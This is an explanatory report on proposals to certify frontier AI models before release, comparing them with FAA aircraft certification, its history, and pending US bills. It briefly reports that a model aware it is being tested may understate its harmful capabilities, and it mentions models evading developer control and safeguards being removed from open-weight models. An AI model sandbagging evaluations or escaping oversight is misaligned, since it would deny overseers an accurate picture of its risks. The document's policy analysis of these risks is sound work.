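# Certifying AI systems before sale or deployment, and whether aircraft certification is a workable model

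## What certification means and why aircraft are the comparison

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. Buyers depend on it when they cannot judge a product themselves. An airline passenger cannot tell whether an engineer calculated the strength of a wing correctly, and buyers of AI systems face the same difficulty. In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all called for outside testing of the most capable AI models before public release. *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that each pointed to an existing regulator as an example to follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft, in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

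### Evaluation, audit, certification and approval

These four words name different acts, though people who argue about AI policy often use them interchangeably. An evaluation tests an AI model or system for particular capabilities or behaviour. For example, a tester might ask a model two hundred questions about cultivating dangerous viruses and count the correct answers. The result is a measurement, which does not by itself settle whether anyone should sell the model.

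An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims, records and practices. A visiting team might read the developer's logs to check whether the company ran the virus questions as it publicly claimed, and on the same version of the model that it sells. The auditors must know beforehand what they are checking against. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish for this kind of work, includes this point in a note to its definition of an audit.

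Certification comes later, when a body has reviewed the evidence, decided that the product meets the standard, and said so in a statement under its own name. For example, a body might certify that a model refused at least a stated share of requests for help with weapons under a published test procedure. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, therefore treated independent evaluation as a prerequisite for certification in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). The statement is meant to give assurance, but according to ISO/IEC it carries no legal guarantee of its own.

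Legal force comes from approval, a decision that allows a company to release a product or a customer to use it. If a law forbids releasing a powerful model without a government permit, the permit is an approval, and the agency that grants it may first ask to see a certificate. NTIA described mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. It thought licensing all AI systems would be impractical because so many products will contain AI, and it noted a concern that licences favour companies already in the market. In aviation, when the FAA certifies a design, it also approves it.

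Certification also depends on who does the checking. A developer that tests its own model before launch does a first-party check. The check is still first-party if the developer pays outside testers but dictates what they may examine, because the testers are then acting on its behalf and under its control. A hospital that tries out a medical chatbot before buying it does a second-party check, because it has a user's interest in the result. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result. ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for third parties and call a company's statement about its own product a "declaration".

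Government agencies do not fit neatly into this scheme. ISO/IEC class regulators who protect consumers as second parties because they represent users. Writers on AI policy use "third party" more broadly, to mean any body, public or private, that neither makes nor buys the product. Amodei, for example, counts both a government agency and a set of private organisations as possible third-party evaluators.

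### Models, systems and how they reach users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so a law that applies only to frontier models needs a way to identify them. Anthropic's policy framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and that also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would instead use scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes that a standards body choose the benchmarks and keep them up to date. A computing threshold is easier to apply because a developer knows how much computing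 it has used before anyone runs a test. But Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing over time and eventually wants to switch to criteria based on capability.

A model is only one part of the AI system that people use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters together with their architecture. The parameters, most of which are called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture is the plan for computing with them. A model can receive a question or send an email only as part of an AI system, which the paper defines as one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. In a typical product, the other components include standing instructions to the model, tools such as a web browser, and permissions that limit which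 files or accounts it may access. The product also has safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. Some safeguards change the weights, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, while others operate outside the model, such as a filter that scans each answer.

Two legal cases described by Sun and colleagues show why the distinction between an AI model and an AI system matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of the application had drawn out the behaviour. In Italy, the dispute concerned the model instead. The data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the service at the time. The service returned after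 OpenAI added disclosures, which changed the system, but the disputed data may have stayed embedded in the model. Existing definitions have given lawmakers little help. Sun and colleagues surveyed academic and official texts and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", with some counted twice and many unclear about where one ends and the other begins.

Most often, the developer of a frontier model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and people use the model over the internet through a website, an app or a connection for other software. The developer can change the model for everyone at once or switch it off. A model may also come inside a product, such as a phone, a car or an office program. The product's maker adds its own instructions and tools, so two companies shape the resulting system and neither may have tested all of it.

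Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and people with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models privately and alter them as they like. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed models, depending on the capability. It describes the spread of risk from a release as irreversible and the models' safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

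### The three aviation certificates

Aircraft certification involves three certificates. A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft and all its component parts (FAA, *How it Works*, 2026). A production certificate approves a manufacturer to build duplicates of that design (FAA, *Production Certificates*). An airworthiness certificate authorises an individual aircraft to fly (FAA, *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*).

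The textbook *Airworthiness*, excerpted on GlobalSpec, explains that an aircraft may not take off with only a type certificate. A manufacturer with a production certificate can obtain the airworthiness certificate each new aircraft needs without further proof of compliance, because the FAA has already examined both the design and the factory. A manufacturer without a production certificate must make every aircraft available for inspection, and the FAA normally stops offering those inspections six months after it issues the type certificate.

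The type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, is the certificate most relevant to AI because the proposals for AI are about examining a design before the public uses it. Manufacturing matters less for AI, since copying a file of weights is trivial compared with building an airliner.

### The comparison and its rivals

Amodei groups AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, which the modern economy needs but which are "capable of killing large numbers of people if designed or operated poorly". He wants the law to make developers put frontier models through tests and audits, much as aircraft makers must test airplanes. If a model falls short of high standards, he says, its release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

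This was a change of position. Until then, Anthropic had mostly backed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results because, Amodei says, nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify binding rules, and cites the cybersecurity risks that came to light with Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models. He also says the analogy may not last, because the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, and he would then want stricter measures. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he had listed testing and auditing alongside other principles, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, which have no counterpart in aircraft certification.

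Others take different regulators as their model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, has argued since 2023 for a system like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which weighs a medicine's benefits against its harms, though he uses an aviation term for it, "preflight testing", in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. Hassabis prefers the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokerage firms and is funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Sam Altman of OpenAI looks to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

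Choosing a certification model also means deciding how much power to give the government. Axios found that the three company heads largely agreed on independent testing but were divided over whether the government alone should have the final say. Amodei would let a federal agency block releases from the start, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews. The Trump administration had publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", although fears about cyberattacks led it to intervene twice that summer over particular frontier models. The people asking for these rules also run large AI companies, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process. Axios reported critics' fear that such rules would entrench these companies against start-ups and open-source developers.

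### What aircraft certification relies on

An aviation authority's power to refuse a design is useful only because other conditions are in place. Six of them matter for the comparison, and for each we can ask whether it also holds for AI.

1. Is there a fixed design? The type design of an aircraft includes drawings and specifications against which an inspector can compare any aircraft that leaves the factory. The weights of a model usually stay the same after deployment, but a developer can rewrite the instructions, tools and filters around them in an afternoon.

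2. Is there an agreed standard? Early in each project the FAA establishes the certification basis, the exact list of rules that the design must meet, with special conditions where the ordinary rules do not cover a novel feature. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI by statistical methods, cites aviation as proof that complex systems can have verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds, and argues that AI regulation lacks them. Its main example supports this only in part: DO-178, the aviation standard for airborne software, chiefly governs how engineers develop and document the code and sets no failure rate for it. A fixed list has dangers too. Amodei reports from Anthropic's own voluntary rules that requirements of little importance can swallow most of the effort while some of the biggest risks never made the list.

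3. Does the evidence predict behaviour in use? Applicants to the FAA supply engineering data and fly the aircraft in extensive tests, and an aircraft flies the same way whether or not an inspector is on board. With AI models that is no longer a safe assumption. Bengio and colleagues call for research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that detects a test may understate its harmful capabilities.

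4. Is the certifier competent and independent? ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. Competence in AI is expensive, and the two requirements can pull apart: Hassabis expects that a standards body would need mostly industry money to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale testing.

5. Does anyone control changes after approval? Under the FAA's *Standard Airworthiness Certificates*, a certificate stays valid only while the aircraft meets its approved type design, remains in a condition for safe operation, and undergoes maintenance and alterations according to the regulations. An AI developer can replace the model behind a website overnight, and the users may not notice.

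6. Can the authority withdraw approval, and does withdrawal have any effect? A production certificate normally lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. A government could in the same way order a company to take an online model out of service. Nobody can call back weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

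## How certification became a condition of selling aircraft

For more than two decades after the Wright brothers' first flights in 1903, Americans could build, sell and fly airplanes without any federal check of the design. After the First World War, pilots bought surplus army trainers cheaply and toured the country selling rides and stunt shows. Insurance companies set up the first national inspection system because they needed a way to assess the risk before they could price it.

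### The insurers' scheme

Before 1921, insurers usually relied on pilots' own statements of their experience. Many pilots added flying hours or left out accidents, according to UL (2019), the safety-testing organisation that began as Underwriters' Laboratories. In 1920, the insurers' association asked the Laboratories for help. From July 1921, the association's members would insure an aircraft against fire, theft or collision only if the Laboratories had registered it.

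The Laboratories soon also offered airworthiness certificates, valid for twelve months. An engineer inspected the aircraft and filled in a 17-page form, then a pilot flew it while the engineer stayed on the ground for his own safety. The Laboratories hired 33 inspectors across the country but certified only 11 aircraft between 1922 and 1925. The country had an estimated 1,200 civil pilots in 1921, and the Laboratories registered only 47 of them in four years. Owners without insurance could ignore the scheme. Private inspectors also had no power to build airways or enforce traffic rules, and the aviation department closed in 1925.

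### The 1926 Act and the first type certificate

U.S. President Calvin Coolidge signed the *Air Commerce Act* on May 20, 1926. According to the FAA, industry leaders had urged him to sign it because they believed airplanes could not reach their commercial potential without federal action. Besides providing for inspectors, the Act authorised the government to lay out airways and directed the Weather Bureau to supply forecasts for pilots.

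Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to rate aircraft for airworthiness. The Secretary could demand full details of a design, including the calculations behind it, and could accept reports from the manufacturer's qualified employees, an early form of the delegation the FAA uses today. Rejected applicants could request a public hearing. Flying without a required certificate carried a civil penalty of $500, which the government could collect by seizing the aircraft.

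The detailed rules took effect on December 31, 1926. The airworthiness requirements filled only seven pages (General Aviation News, 2011) but were specific. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Air Commerce Regulations* (1927) sorted airplanes into five weight classes and gave each class its own load factors, the multiples of the normal load that the structure had to bear. In one standard flight condition, the wings of an airplane weighing up to 2,500 pounds had to bear 6.5 times the normal load, and those of an airplane over 13,500 pounds had to bear 4 times. Landing gear had to survive a drop of 18 to 24 inches with the airplane fully loaded. A new engine design had to run for 50 hours on a test bench, at least five of them at full throttle.

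The department also had a quick way to find underpowered designs. Officials divided the airplane's loaded weight by its horsepower and, separately, by its wing area. If the product of the two results was over 200, or their sum was over 30, the airplane had to pass a flight test in which it took off within 1,000 feet, climbed 250 feet in the first minute, and stopped within 1,000 feet of touching down.

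None of this made a type certificate compulsory, but companies had a commercial reason to seek one long before the law required it. Private pleasure aircraft needed no licence, and manufacturers of commercial aircraft could choose whether to apply for a type certificate. But a manufacturer without one had to put every aircraft it built through the same analysis and tests, according to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*, an FAA history. A manufacturer with a certificate could give each buyer a sworn statement that the airplane matched the approved design. The buyer then needed only an inspection and a short flight test to get a licence. If an inspector had recently tested the airplane at the factory, a check of its equipment was enough.

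The first type certificate went to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane. Buhl applied on January 31, 1927, and received the certificate on March 29. The Commerce Department issued 21 type certificates in 1927 and had issued 287 by January 1930, according to the FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*. Clyde Cessna expected officials to examine the wing of his new monoplane closely, so he made it stronger than necessary and hired an MIT professor to do the stress analysis, according to King Air Magazine's *"Monoplanes Cessna" Part 1*.

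Britain had started earlier, in 1919, when its government allowed civil flying to resume and began requiring a certificate of airworthiness for aircraft that carried paying passengers. These certificates had to be renewed, and Wonders of World Aviation, an illustrated series from the 1930s, shows engineers inspecting the engine and airframe and replacing worn parts before renewal.

### Later laws and the accidents behind them

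The 1926 Act also told the Secretary of Commerce to investigate accidents and publish their causes. The U.S. Congress (1934) amended the Act to strengthen investigations with public hearings, compulsory testimony and official statements of probable cause, and to provide for minimum safety standards for airlines. In 1935 an airliner crash in Missouri killed US Senator Bronson Cutting. The Senate's inquiry harshly criticized the Department of Commerce and helped bring about the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which moved safety regulation to a new independent authority. The 1938 Act wrote the type, production and airworthiness certificates into statute. It also widened the definition of air commerce to include any flight that might endanger interstate traffic, which brought most private flying under the certificate rules.

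In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. That accident and later collisions led Congress to pass the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress mainly wanted to put one body in charge of the airspace, and it carried over the certification provisions largely unchanged.

Individual rules have similar origins. TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, killing 230 people, after fuel vapour ignited in a tank. In 2001 the FAA ordered manufacturers to review the fuel tanks of their larger turbine-powered airliners for anything that could start a fire. The order, which still appears at the start of the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, covered designs certified as early as 1958. Aircraft with this hazard had therefore been passing certification for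 decades before an accident exposed it.

The officials who wrote the 1926 rules could learn from more than twenty years of broken wings and failed engines. Certifiers of frontier AI have a few years of incidents to learn from, and none involving the worst harms that AI companies warn about, such as an engineered pandemic.

### What the law forbids

US law does not forbid selling an uncertified aircraft, and it did not in 1926. The main prohibition today, in the U.S. Code section *Prohibitions and exemption*, is on operating a civil aircraft in air commerce without a current airworthiness certificate. The only product whose sale that section restricts is aviation fuel. FAA regulations separately restrict the sale of some replacement parts.

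The limits on manufacturing are also narrow, applying to new aircraft built from a certified design. Under the eCFR, anyone building these must hold the type certificate or a licence from its owner, and must meet the FAA's production rules. A company may still design and build an entirely new aircraft, as it must to have a prototype to test, and the FAA lets prototypes fly under experimental certificates.

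An airliner without a type certificate is unsellable in practice because its buyer could not use it. It cannot obtain a standard airworthiness certificate, which an airline needs to carry passengers on it. Airlines do order new models and plan for their delivery before the authority has finished certifying them, as the Lyncean Group's *How Long Does it Take to Certify a Commercial Airliner?* describes, but they cannot start service until it has.

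Penalties have grown since 1926. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that knowingly presents an aircraft that does not match its approved design for a first airworthiness certificate can owe up to $1 million per aircraft.

An AI law drafted this way would forbid running an uncertified model but not selling one. The distinction would matter little for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the seller is also the operator. For downloadable weights, regulators would have to enforce the law against everyone who runs a copy, and those people are much harder to find than airliner owners.

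### From application to certificate

The FAA now divides a certification project into seven phases. In the first, the company briefs the agency on the proposed aircraft and applies with preliminary data and a three-view drawing, which applicants also had to supply in 1927. The design must normally meet the rules in force on the date of application, which protects the company from new requirements partway through the project. But an application lasts only five years for a large airliner and three for most other aircraft, unless the FAA agrees at the outset to a longer period. A company that runs over must either apply again under current rules or get an extension and meet the rules in force on a later date than its original application.

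Next, the FAA decides which rules form the certification basis. Some set numerical limits on how often a dangerous failure may occur. Any special conditions for novel features must provide safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules. The agency and the company work through difficult questions in documents called issue papers.

The company then writes certification plans that propose how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA settles the acceptance criteria at this stage, before there are any results.

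While the company prepares for production, the FAA audits its factory and quality controls. The company must then inspect and test the prototype itself and show that it matches the drawings. After that, it normally may not change the aircraft before presenting it to the FAA, so the agency tests the same aircraft the company tested. FAA inspectors compare the prototype with the design, and the agency then authorises the official flight tests. Company employees acting on the FAA's behalf may do part of this checking.

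Some flights test compliance with particular rules, while others show whether the aircraft and its equipment work reliably over time. The reliability flights must total at least 300 hours if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine new to certified aircraft, and at least 150 hours otherwise. If the company's pilot is unwilling to make a required flight, the company must stop testing until it has corrected the problem.

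At the end, the company signs a statement that it has complied with every requirement. The FAA must find that the design meets the applicable rules, or that other features make up for any shortfall. It must also find that nothing about the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category, so it can refuse a design over a danger that no rule covers. If the FAA makes both findings, the company is legally entitled to the type certificate, even if officials doubt that the country needs another airliner.

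A final review of the factory leads to the production certificate, and the owner of each finished aircraft can then apply for its airworthiness certificate. Later design changes need separate approval.

### Time and cost

The FAA says it now takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft and three to five years to certify a major revision of an existing type. Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, a revision, took from January 2012 to March 2017. In Europe, EASA's *Aircraft certification* gives five years as the set period for a large aircraft, with extensions if necessary. Reviews were once much shorter. The Lyncean Group lists the Douglas DC-9, certified in 1965, as the airliner certified most quickly, at 205 days, but its chart covers only the period after first flight, while the FAA's figures cover the whole project.

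The FAA gives no typical cost for certification, which is hard to separate from the rest of development because a careful manufacturer would run many of the same tests anyway. Much of the expense comes from having to pay engineers and keep test aircraft flying for years before the first delivery. The government also needs expert staff, and the FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. Flying reported in *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* that the agency was working on a plan to cut time and cost, at a time when Boeing was struggling with long delays to two versions of the 737 MAX and its new 777X.

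Congress is also trying to make the process more predictable. On July 22, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act (S. 3885), which deals with advanced air mobility, a category that includes small electric aircraft that take off vertically. The bill would give the FAA 180 days to publish a certification plan for these aircraft and 270 days to publish expected time ranges for steps such as issue papers and special conditions (Ryan, *Congress Targets AAM Certification Timelines*, 2026). The ranges would not bind the agency, and companies could not sue over missed dates. The FAA could also exclude safety-critical matters from the timelines, according to *Bipartisan Curtis bill to update FAA certification process passes Senate committee* (Ripon Advance, 2026), which lists Boeing and several makers of electric aircraft among the bill's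 supporters.

The bill concentrates on the steps for designs that the existing rules do not fit. Frontier AI has no body of established rules comparable to aviation's, so almost every question in an early AI certification would be of this kind.

### Accident rates and what explains them

Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, at the start of the jet age, and fewer than five by 1969, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, which used Boeing's data. IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, or about 0.18 per million. IATA's data include propeller aircraft and Boeing's do not, so the comparison is rough, but the rate has fallen by a factor of well over a hundred.

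The improvement has continued. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts the fatal accident rate for 2016 to 2025 at 60% below that of the previous decade. That figure excludes the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 241 people on board, because an international study group had not yet determined its accident category.

None of these figures isolates the effect of certification. Large American airliners needed certificates in 1959 just as they did in 1969, so the requirement itself cannot explain the steep fall between those years. Boeing's figures for hull losses, accidents that destroy an aircraft or damage it beyond economic repair, point the same way:

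| Aircraft | Hull losses per million departures, 1959–2025 |
|---|---|
| Early jets no longer in commercial service | 5.65 |
| 737-100 and -200 | 1.76 |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 0.88 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 0.16 |
| 737 MAX | 0.27 |

Every version of the 737 in the table had FAA certification, yet the rates differ by a factor of eleven. Better technology probably accounts for part of the difference. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits new technologies in each generation of aircraft and continuous smaller improvements, although Airbus has an interest in that explanation because it sells new aircraft. The certification rules also became more demanding over the same period. And the older models did much of their flying when navigation, weather forecasting and air traffic control were worse, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to safer design.

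Safety also depends on how airlines operate. From 2021 to 2025, IATA's member airlines had 0.80 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.27 for all airlines. Members and non-members fly many of the same certified models, so differences in training, maintenance, routes and airports probably explain much of the gap.

Much of what went wrong in the 36 jet accidents Boeing lists for 2025 falls outside a design review. In ten of them, the tail struck the runway during landing. The deadliest was a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people. Certification is more relevant to the accident in Louisville, where an engine separated from the wing of a 34-year-old cargo jet during takeoff and 14 people died, although maintenance matters there as well as the original design.

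Nobody can measure how much of the improvement came from certification. Its clearest contribution has been to make the lessons of accidents binding on every manufacturer, as the FAA did with fuel tanks after Flight 800. This depended on investigators who could examine the wreckage, establish a cause and publish it. An AI certification scheme without such investigators would lack one of the main sources of aviation's rules.

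## What the AI proposals would require before release

An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of airliner until the FAA has found that the design meets rules set in advance. Only two of the main American proposals for frontier AI, a detailed scheme from 2024 and a Senate bill from December 2026, would clearly make a developer wait for a comparable decision on every covered model. The rest combine outside reviews, emergency powers and voluntary certificates, and often let a developer release a model without anyone's permission.

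### A scheme copied from type certification

Of the AI proposals, Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) imitates the FAA most closely. It proposes a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. The agency would oversee any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold no model had reached when Salvador wrote.

The developer would need permission before it began training. Its application would describe the model's architecture, its training data and the security of the data centres. It would also include predictions, each with a tolerance range, of how well the model will perform at several checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training. A board of agency officials and independent experts would check the reasoning. A developer that overestimated performance would have to pay for security it did not need, while underestimating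 it would risk a pause in the middle of training.

Under Salvador's proposal, the agency draws up the certification basis during the several months of training, while the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each requirement. The developer then runs the experiments. The agency, which has full access to the weights, repeats a sample of the experiments and should consider keeping its choice of sample secret. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, alter the model or ask to release it in a more restricted setting. After an alteration, the developer must repeat a large sample of the tests it has already done.

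At the end, the agency issues a deployment card that lists the permitted conditions of use, and any other deployment is illegal. The developer must keep testing the model's capabilities after release, but the certificate does not need regular renewal.

Salvador is stricter than the FAA about the early stages. An aircraft company may build a prototype without asking permission, but Salvador wants a check before training because thieves could steal a powerful model, or its developer could use it internally, long before its public release. The scheme sets out a procedure but leaves the list of requirements to the future agency, suggesting only what some might look like, such as a low rate of biased answers on a standard test. The FAA's requirements for airliners are already specific. For example, a twin-engine airplane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at one stage of takeoff,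 and emergency lights must last ten minutes.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the same department and threshold. It would have required developers to take part in government testing before release and to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The testing was partly meant to gather evidence, since the department would also have had to produce a plan for permanent federal oversight.

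### Anthropic's proposals

In June 2026 Amodei named the FAA as a model for regulating AI. The detailed *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published with his essay would require considerably less than the FAA does. It covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse.

Most of the duties concern testing and disclosure. A covered developer would test its own models for the four risks and publish a safety framework explaining how it makes decisions. Every six months it would publish a report on the overall risk from its models. It would also publish a system card describing a model's abilities and test results whenever it released a model to the general public that was materially more capable in one of the four areas, or had materially weaker safeguards, than a comparable earlier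 model. Once a year it would certify to a government agency that it had followed its own safety framework. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary this is a declaration, because the company vouches for itself.

The developer must "regularly" engage an independent evaluator, who reads the unredacted risk report, examines the most capable models, questions the company, and publishes a review that states any disagreement with the company's conclusions. This arrangement does not tie the review to a launch. For example, a developer might finish a model in March that is much better than its predecessors at breaking into computer networks. It could test the model, publish a system card and put the model on sale the same week. The evaluator's review might follow in the summer, after the next risk report.

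Anthropic then offers legislators a range of enforcement options. In the fullest one, an agency could act after any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's review found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

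The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests legislators could start with something lighter.

The burden of proof would therefore fall on the agency, whereas in aviation it falls on the manufacturer. An AI developer could sell its model until the agency established a violation, but an aircraft manufacturer must show that its design complies before anyone may use it commercially. One of Anthropic's suggested safeguards would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk, whereas the FAA can refuse a design over a danger that no rule covers. Another safeguard would require the agency to sue instead of issuing an order itself.

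In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would give the government even narrower power to block models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of large-scale harm, defined as over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had evaded its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that the leading laboratories have disclosed no incident that caused harm on that scale. The department could still argue that such harm was foreseeable,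 but it would have no past case to show the judge.

The draft drew heavy criticism, which Hashim (2026) collected and largely agreed with in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Evaluators could certify their own qualifications. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not be told to consider the harm from leaving it available. The bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set standards to replace them. Hashim concluded that the bill arguably made it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it already was. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House, but called it "pretty reasonable". Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company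 would revise the language on state laws.

Amodei's November essay asks for more, and for some of it much earlier in a model's life. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists five proposals:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access"
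- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps develop its successors
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, and that the government could stop training as well as release if a model's capabilities had advanced beyond its safeguards. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day version of the wait. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, which clearly departs from the October draft.

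### Voluntary certificates and a test without a veto

The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would review models before release, but in the first stage a developer that disliked the body's conclusions could release its model anyway. The developer's main reason to listen would be the reaction of customers, insurers and politicians if it ignored a published warning.

OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to submit a frontier model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre in the Commerce Department, before releasing it. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead without its results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a marked-up commentary on the blueprint, observes that the strength of the requirement therefore depends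 on CAISI's staffing. The institute also questions OpenAI's assumption that a new market of private assessors should do much of the assessment. It argues that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are roughly five frontier developers to assess.

Drug regulators have worked under similar deadlines. Salvador recounts that in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress passed a law that gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and let the agency demand evidence from clinical trials.

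In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes that the government license private bodies to certify developers that choose to apply. In return, certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The government could revoke the licence of any private body that neglected its duties.

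Ball's arrangement resembles the American insurers' aircraft register of 1921, which owners without insurance could ignore. His certificates would likewise appeal only to companies that expect costly lawsuits. Lawmakers would also have to reduce the pressure that lawsuits put on developers, a change that Anthropic and Amodei both oppose. In a passage quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for carelessness.

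### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, three competing bills would set federal rules, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The oldest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. According to the commentator amuse in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the July text sorts companies by size. Large developers would publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check each year whether they follow it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also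 have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, if followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This review would cover the company's plan for managing its models, whereas an aircraft type certificate covers one particular design. Separate emergency powers would cover imminent catastrophes.

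Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte's name on it. The July text would have stopped states from adding their own requirements, such as audits and incident reports. The revised bill would let more protective state laws stand, according to a November 19 summary reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

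Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Of the three proposals, it is the closest to FAA certification, although private verification organisations would assess the models. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does through the June 2026 executive order and its direct interventions on particular models.

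The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before public release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Maloy, the draft's one Republican sponsor, wants developers to show they have "done their homework" before their models are widely used, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026),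 published by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

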